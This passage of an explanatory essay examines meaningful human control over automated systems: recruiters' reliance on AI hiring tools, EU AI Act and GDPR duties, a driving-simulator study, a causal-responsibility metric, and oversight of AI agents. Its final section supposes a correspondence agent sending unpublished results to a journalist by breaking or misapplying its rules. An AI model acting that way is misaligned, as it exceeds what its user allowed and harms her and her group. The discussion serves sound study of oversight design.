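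More encouraging evidence comes from Jobindex, a Danish job portal where recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs that Jobindex's recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, recruiters could review or skip a list of AI recommendations, then search for candidates themselves. Recruiters working without the AI produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. Those who went through the recommendations and then searched for more candidates produced the fairest lists.

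Unlike recruiters at the invented employer, Jobindex's recruiters can find people the AI did not recommend. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photos and gender, which may explain part of the result. The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often according to the industry or the difficulty of the job, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Kaya also works for Jobindex. The study is therefore only tentative evidence that human review works better when people can look beyond the AI's list.

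Recruiters may not notice when they have lost this kind of control. For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 American recruiters who use generative AI. Most felt the decisions were theirs, although AI often wrote the criteria, filtered the applicants or summarised the interviews. One said she did not have to double-check the applicants her filter removed. Another moved the 15% of candidates approved by an AI agent to the next stage "almost blindly", but still felt in control because "I am still the responsible one". That reasoning reverses the rule behind property 3, which makes ability a precondition of responsibility.

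The 22 recruiters' answers show that asking a manager "Do you feel in control?" is a poor way to check property 3. The recruiters were a small group of volunteers, so their answers do not show how common their attitude is.

### Property 4: explaining the score and recording who decided

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want explanations that connect what a candidate did in the interview to what competence means in that job. For example, an explanation could tell a nursing candidate, "You suggested one way to calm an anxious patient, and this ward looks for nurses who try several," rather than just "Creativity: 48." The candidate could then dispute the explanation, and the hospital could notice if it had never meant that by creativity.

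The explanation must also be true. If the low score came from a flat tone of voice, the sentence about anxious patients would be false. Candidates may be unable to tell, since one of van der Ploeg's participants partly recognised herself in a deliberately nonsensical report. The employer would have to check whether scores change when the stated reasons change.

The forward link requires whoever sets the pass mark to know that this is a decision about people. If 230 candidates would pass at 65 points and 150 at 70, choosing 70 rejects another 80 people, and the person who chooses it should know this and be ready to defend it. The people who selected the training data have a similar responsibility. The managers who wrote the old appraisals are a harder case, because they probably thought they were assessing a colleague and had no idea that their opinions would later help to reject strangers.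 The employer cannot change what they knew at the time, so someone has to review the appraisals and take responsibility for using them.

The backward link requires a record of who set the pass mark, who chose the training data and why, and which version of the software scored each candidate. The record helps only if someone consults it, and a rejected applicant who sees no score has little reason to suspect a mistake. The employer should therefore tell candidates when software has rejected them and give them a person to appeal to.

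### What EU law requires

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned using AI in the workplace to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply this ban to recruitment. The invented software infers traits, not emotions, so the ban does not clearly cover it. The ban probably would apply if the software detected enthusiasm in a candidate's voice and used that to score willingness to learn. Removing the face and voice analysis would avoid the ban, but a score based on words alone would still raise Aizenberg and colleagues' objection.

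The system would be high-risk in any case, because the AI Act classifies all systems for recruitment, candidate filtering and evaluation that way, as *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, points out. High-risk systems must have human oversight and come with information about their capabilities and limitations. For hiring systems, these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

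The General Data Protection Regulation, an older law, is more directly relevant to the 850 rejections. It gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The rejections are still automated even when a manager carefully reviews the 150 applicants who passed.

Human oversight may also achieve less than it is meant to under the AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on AI. But the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment knew that one system could lead them to discriminate, and they still followed it as often as the fair one. They were warned about the software's bias, not their own tendency to defer to it, so a warning about that tendency might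 have more effect. The Commission's own EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

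## How to tell whether the properties are met, and what they leave undecided

Checking a system's description against the four properties can reveal a missing safeguard, but not how well people control the system in use. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in a driving simulator. Cavalcante Siebert and two co-authors from the 2022 paper took part, so the Delft group was again examining its own idea.

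### Two ways of sharing a steering wheel

The researchers recruited 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 from the student and research community in Delft. Each wore a virtual reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel. The simulated car travelled along a two-lane rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, and the drivers could only steer. They had to overtake slower traffic by moving into the oncoming lane. After practice, each driver completed one manual trial and eight automated ones, four in each of two modes.

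**Haptic shared control** is the joint steering described earlier, which lets the driver feel the automation's intended steering through the wheel. In **traded control**, only the driver or the automation steers at a time. When the driver pushed the wheel beyond a small threshold, the automation disengaged completely. It gradually resumed steering once the driver had relaxed for more than a second.

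In every automated trial, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected them. It gave no alarm, so only the driver could prevent the collision. The researchers had warned participants that the automation might fail and that they would need to intervene.

After each automated trial, the drivers rated several statements from 1 to 10. One was about whether they had sufficient control (property 3), and another was about whether they felt responsible (property 4). Three covered property 2: whether the car understood the driver, whether the driver understood the car, and whether they were working together. The researchers also asked about safety and trust. They left out property 1 because both modes had the same moral ODD.

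### One prediction out of fifteen

George and colleagues predicted 15 links between these ratings and what the drivers did. Only one held. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reported a stronger sense of control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The other 13 links were not statistically significant.

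The significant result on steering conflict is more solid than the one on reaction time. With 15 tests at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect 0.75 false positives on average even if no links existed. A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 15 ≈ 0.0033. The steering conflict result meets this stricter threshold (p = 0.001), but the reaction time result does not (p = 0.014) and could well be due to chance. The 13 null results are also only weak evidence that no link exists, because a sample of 24 can easily miss a real one.

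If the reversed link is real, complacency might explain it, since drivers who feel in control may watch the road less closely. George and colleagues doubt this because drivers using haptic shared control reported more control and reacted faster than those using traded control. But their statistical model adjusted for the mode, so complacency could still slow drivers down within each mode. George and colleagues also suggest that drivers who react late have to make a bigger correction, which makes them feel more in control.

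Haptic shared control also did better on most of the other comparisons. Drivers used less peak force and had more time left before they would have hit the motorcyclist. They also gave higher ratings for control, understanding the car and working together, although the researchers treat these differences as exploratory. The advantage in reaction time is harder to interpret because the researchers detected the start of a reaction differently in the two modes.

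### Feeling in control is not being in control

Even if the reversed link arose by chance, the study gives no reason to treat a driver's sense of control as a sign of actual control. A driver can feel in control and still react too late, just as some of the recruiters discussed earlier felt in control of decisions they had largely left to software.

The one confirmed prediction raises a similar problem for property 2. The car in the simulator followed a pre-recorded path and never adapted to its driver, so it did not understand anyone. Drivers still felt better understood when the wheel resisted them less. A manufacturer could improve this rating by reducing the wheel's resistance, without improving the car's representation of what the driver wants.

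Drivers gave high ratings for responsibility in both modes. The researchers had told them beforehand that they were responsible, and they apparently accepted this because they had been told, even though the car's failures may have made the responsibility harder to fulfil. As with the Tesla drivers, accepting responsibility is not evidence that they were able to intervene. Their sense of responsibility could still vary during a drive. One participant felt less responsible when the car could have completed the manoeuvre alone and when the wheel forced a movement on them.

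Nobody was in danger in the simulator, which may have made participants take more risks than they would on a road. Many also had little experience of automated cars. George and colleagues used one question for each concept and asked only drivers, not pedestrians or designers. They therefore offer the results as a demonstration of a method, which has six steps:

1. Find a situation in which the person's reasons and the automation's behaviour may conflict.
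2. Decide which of the four properties matter in it.
3. Choose the perceptions to ask people about.
4. Choose behavioural measures that should go with those perceptions.
5. Run the experiment and analyse the results.
6. Optionally, revise the questions and measures in light of what participants say.

Given 13 null results and one reversal, the sixth step should not be optional. George and colleagues also suggest that manufacturers could submit such evaluations as evidence when they seek approval for a car. This seems premature while the ratings are so weakly related to behaviour.

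The planted failure may be the most useful part of the design, because it tests ability directly. An employer could do something similar with the hiring software by giving some strong candidates falsely low scores and counting how many of these errors the manager corrects. A manager who sees only the shortlist would correct none, however confident they felt.

### Calculating who limited whose options

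The backward link needs a different kind of measure, because a driver's feeling of responsibility does not help investigators find the decisions behind an outcome. The simulator study therefore covered only the forward link.

Part of the group has worked on a narrower problem, which is how much each road user contributed to another's situation. In *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that you are partly responsible for what happens to me if you take away my safe options. Their measure compares the safe moves B has, given what A did, with those B would have had if A had made the expected move:

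A's score towards B = (B's safe moves if A does what is expected − B's safe moves given what A did) / (B's safe moves if A does what is expected)

A positive score means A reduced B's options, and a negative score means A increased them. A score of 1 means A left B with no safe move.

In one of their examples, two vehicles are on a lane divided into squares. Each can stay put or move up to four squares in either direction. Vehicle 1 is on the left, with two free squares behind it, and Vehicle 2 is on the right, with plenty of room behind it. One empty square separates them. Both move into that square and collide.

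| Expected move for both | Vehicle 1's score towards vehicle 2 | Vehicle 2's score towards vehicle 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stay put | (6 − 5) / 6 ≈ 0.17 | (4 − 3) / 4 = 0.25 |
| Move two squares to the right | (4 − 5) / 4 = −0.25 | (6 − 3) / 6 = 0.50 |

If the norm is that both vehicles stay still, vehicle 2 gets the higher score. Each vehicle moved one square and took one safe move away from the other, but vehicle 1 had fewer safe moves to begin with, so it lost a larger share of them. If the norm is instead that traffic in this lane keeps moving to the right, vehicle 2's score doubles because it was going the wrong way. Vehicle 1's score becomes negative because it moved only one square, which left vehicle 2 more room than the norm required.

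The collision is the same in both rows, so an investigator cannot use the calculation to assign responsibility until someone has decided how each party should have behaved. In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) compare this task to defining a moral ODD and recommend involving the public in it. The investigator therefore has to settle part of property 1 before measuring property 4.

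The 2025 version replaces squares with continuous movement. For example, a robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of the pedestrian's safe options scores 0.3. If the pedestrian slows down and gives the robot 10% more options, the pedestrian scores −0.1.

Both versions fail when two parties block the same options. Suppose two vehicles drive at a stationary one from opposite sides and leave it no escape. Each moving vehicle scores zero, because the other would have hit the stationary one anyway. In *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) address this by calculating a score for the group, based on what would have happened if all its members had done what was expected. They then look for the smallest groups that make a difference, to avoid holding everyone responsible.

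In one simulation, a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians. The individual scores show that it limits the options of three of them, but the group analysis shows that it helps limit the options of all seven. This resembles the problem of many hands. So far, the group analysis works only in simulated grids, where the agents do not learn or adapt to each other.

All three versions measure causal contribution, which is not enough to assign blame. They leave out what anyone knew or intended, and they cover only a short time window, without the events that led up to it. The continuous version also treats road users as points with no orientation, so it needs more work before it can handle real cars. George and colleagues suggest using it to pick out incidents that experts should investigate further.

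The short time window is the most serious limitation for the backward link. If an automated car scores 0.3 towards a pedestrian, somebody still has to connect that score to the engineers, managers and driver whose decisions influenced the car, some of which may have been made years earlier.

The measure doesn't transfer easily to hiring either. By analogy, the software in the earlier example removes 850 of the manager's 1,000 options, for a score of 0.85. It would get the same score if all 850 were unsuitable, so the score is a poor guide to whether anyone was harmed.

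### What the authors leave open

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard the properties as necessary but not sufficient, and count a system as failing if it completely lacks one. Each property comes in degrees and has several dimensions. They give no threshold for how much is enough because they think this depends on the context. They say the properties do not translate directly into design rules, so engineers still have to find suitable methods and metrics for each system.

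Together, these caveats make it hard for a system to fail outright. The invented car has an alarm and a steering wheel, so it does not completely lack property 3, even if the alarm comes too late to help. The properties are therefore better suited to comparing designs than to certifying one. A car that warns its driver ten seconds before a hazard does better on property 3 than an otherwise identical car that warns two seconds before.

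Comparisons are harder when a change helps with one property and harms something else. In the simulator, some drivers felt more responsible in dangerous moments and less so on monotonous stretches. A designer could keep them alert by making the car need more corrections, but this would make it less safe. The four properties don't specify how to weigh such trade-offs.

People can also be in full control and act unethically. An employer might deliberately use software to reject older applicants, understand exactly how it does this, and record who ordered it, leaving no doubt about whom to blame. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that a system can be under meaningful human control with respect to some people and still produce results that society finds unacceptable. Other safeguards, such as anti-discrimination law, have to address unethical uses of that control.

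Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also expect the moral boundaries of a system to remain blurred, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether it has stayed inside its domain.

The two cases illustrate the properties but do not test them. The simulator study doesn't test them either, because George and colleagues took the properties as given and asked how to measure them. To challenge the claim that all four are necessary, someone would have to find a system that lacks one of them entirely but whose users clearly remain in control and responsible. To support the claim, one could compare similar systems in real use and check whether responsibility gaps are more common where a property is weak.

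### Whose reasons count

The caveat about unethical control leads to a deeper objection. The older applicants have moral reasons too, and if they are among the relevant people, the employer's system does not track the relevant reasons. Whether the system meets the tracking condition therefore depends on who counts as relevant. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) note that the framework leaves open which reasons of which people a system should track, and that the substance of meaningful control depends on the answer.

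Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer part of an answer by distinguishing proximal from distal reasons, a distinction Baum and colleagues adopt. *Proximal* reasons are close to a particular action, such as the intention to brake now. *Distal* reasons are broader and further away in time, such as the plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A car can brake and merge exactly when its driver wants and still fail to follow that plan.

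The distinction between proximal and distal reasons helps designers notice reasons they might otherwise miss, but it doesn't determine whose reasons take priority. The driver's plan to get home and the cyclist's wish to stay alive are both distal. Nor does the distinction separate good reasons from bad ones. Philosophers distinguish *motivating* reasons, which move someone to act, from *normative* reasons, which really count in favour of acting. As Baum and colleagues point out, proximal and distal reasons can be of either kind. An employer's prejudice may well be a motivating reason, but a system that faithfully tracked it would not be morally good.

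The best reply is probably that the norms of each setting should settle these conflicts, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intended. Employment law, for example, can determine which reasons an employer may act on. Property 1 then requires designers to consult the people affected and record the result, so that others can see whose reasons were given priority and object. This is better than leaving the choice hidden in the software, but consultation can reveal a conflict without resolving it. Where no law settles the matter, the manufacturer or the employer will usually make the final choice, and they have an interest in the outcome.

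### AI agents that choose their own steps

The car and the hiring software both have recognisable points at which a person could step in, but AI agents often do not. An agent receives a goal, divides it into smaller tasks and carries them out with little supervision. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. It drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour.

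There is little point in having the agent if the leader approves every message, but if she only reviews its overall behaviour from time to time, she may discover a harmful pattern after the damage is done. Baum and colleagues conclude that reacting to what such agents do is not enough to control them.

They propose that the leader should also exercise control beforehand by writing a *normative agenda*. This contains the rules, constraints and values that the agent must follow and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back to her. After the agent has acted, she inspects its logs and its justifications for its choices, and improves the agenda. The agenda has to be more explicit than instructions to a human assistant, who would pick up many of the group's values from colleagues and could ask about the rest.

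On this view, the tracking condition still applies to agents but mainly concerns distal reasons. The four properties also carry over reasonably well. The agenda serves as a moral operational design domain (ODD) and as part of the shared representations. The conditions for handing matters back support the leader's ability to intervene, and the logs help with the backward link.

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways this can fail, and each points to a different place to look for responsibility. Suppose the agent sends unpublished results to a journalist. The leader may have forgotten to include confidentiality in the agenda (specification), the software may have turned her rule into something the agent could not apply properly (translation), or the agent may have broken a clear rule (compliance). If nobody notices the leak in the logs, inspection has also failed.

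The proposal shares a weakness with the car's alarm. A rule such as "ask me if you are unsure" protects the leader only if the agent recognises that it should be unsure. An agent that mistakes a journalist for a collaborator may send the file without asking, much as the simulated car steered at the motorcyclist without warning. An independent block on sending certain files would prevent this, but only where someone had foreseen the harm.

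Baum and colleagues' view is also in some tension with property 3. They argue that the leader must answer for what the agent does even if she is not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. This fits the rule about ability, authority and responsibility if answering for the agent means explaining what happened and what she did to prevent it, but not if it means taking the blame for something she could not have prevented.

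The properties also leave open whose reasons count. The leader writes the agenda, but the agent also deals with students, journalists and colleagues. A student whose request the agent declines has a stake in its priorities but no say in them unless the leader asks for the student's view.
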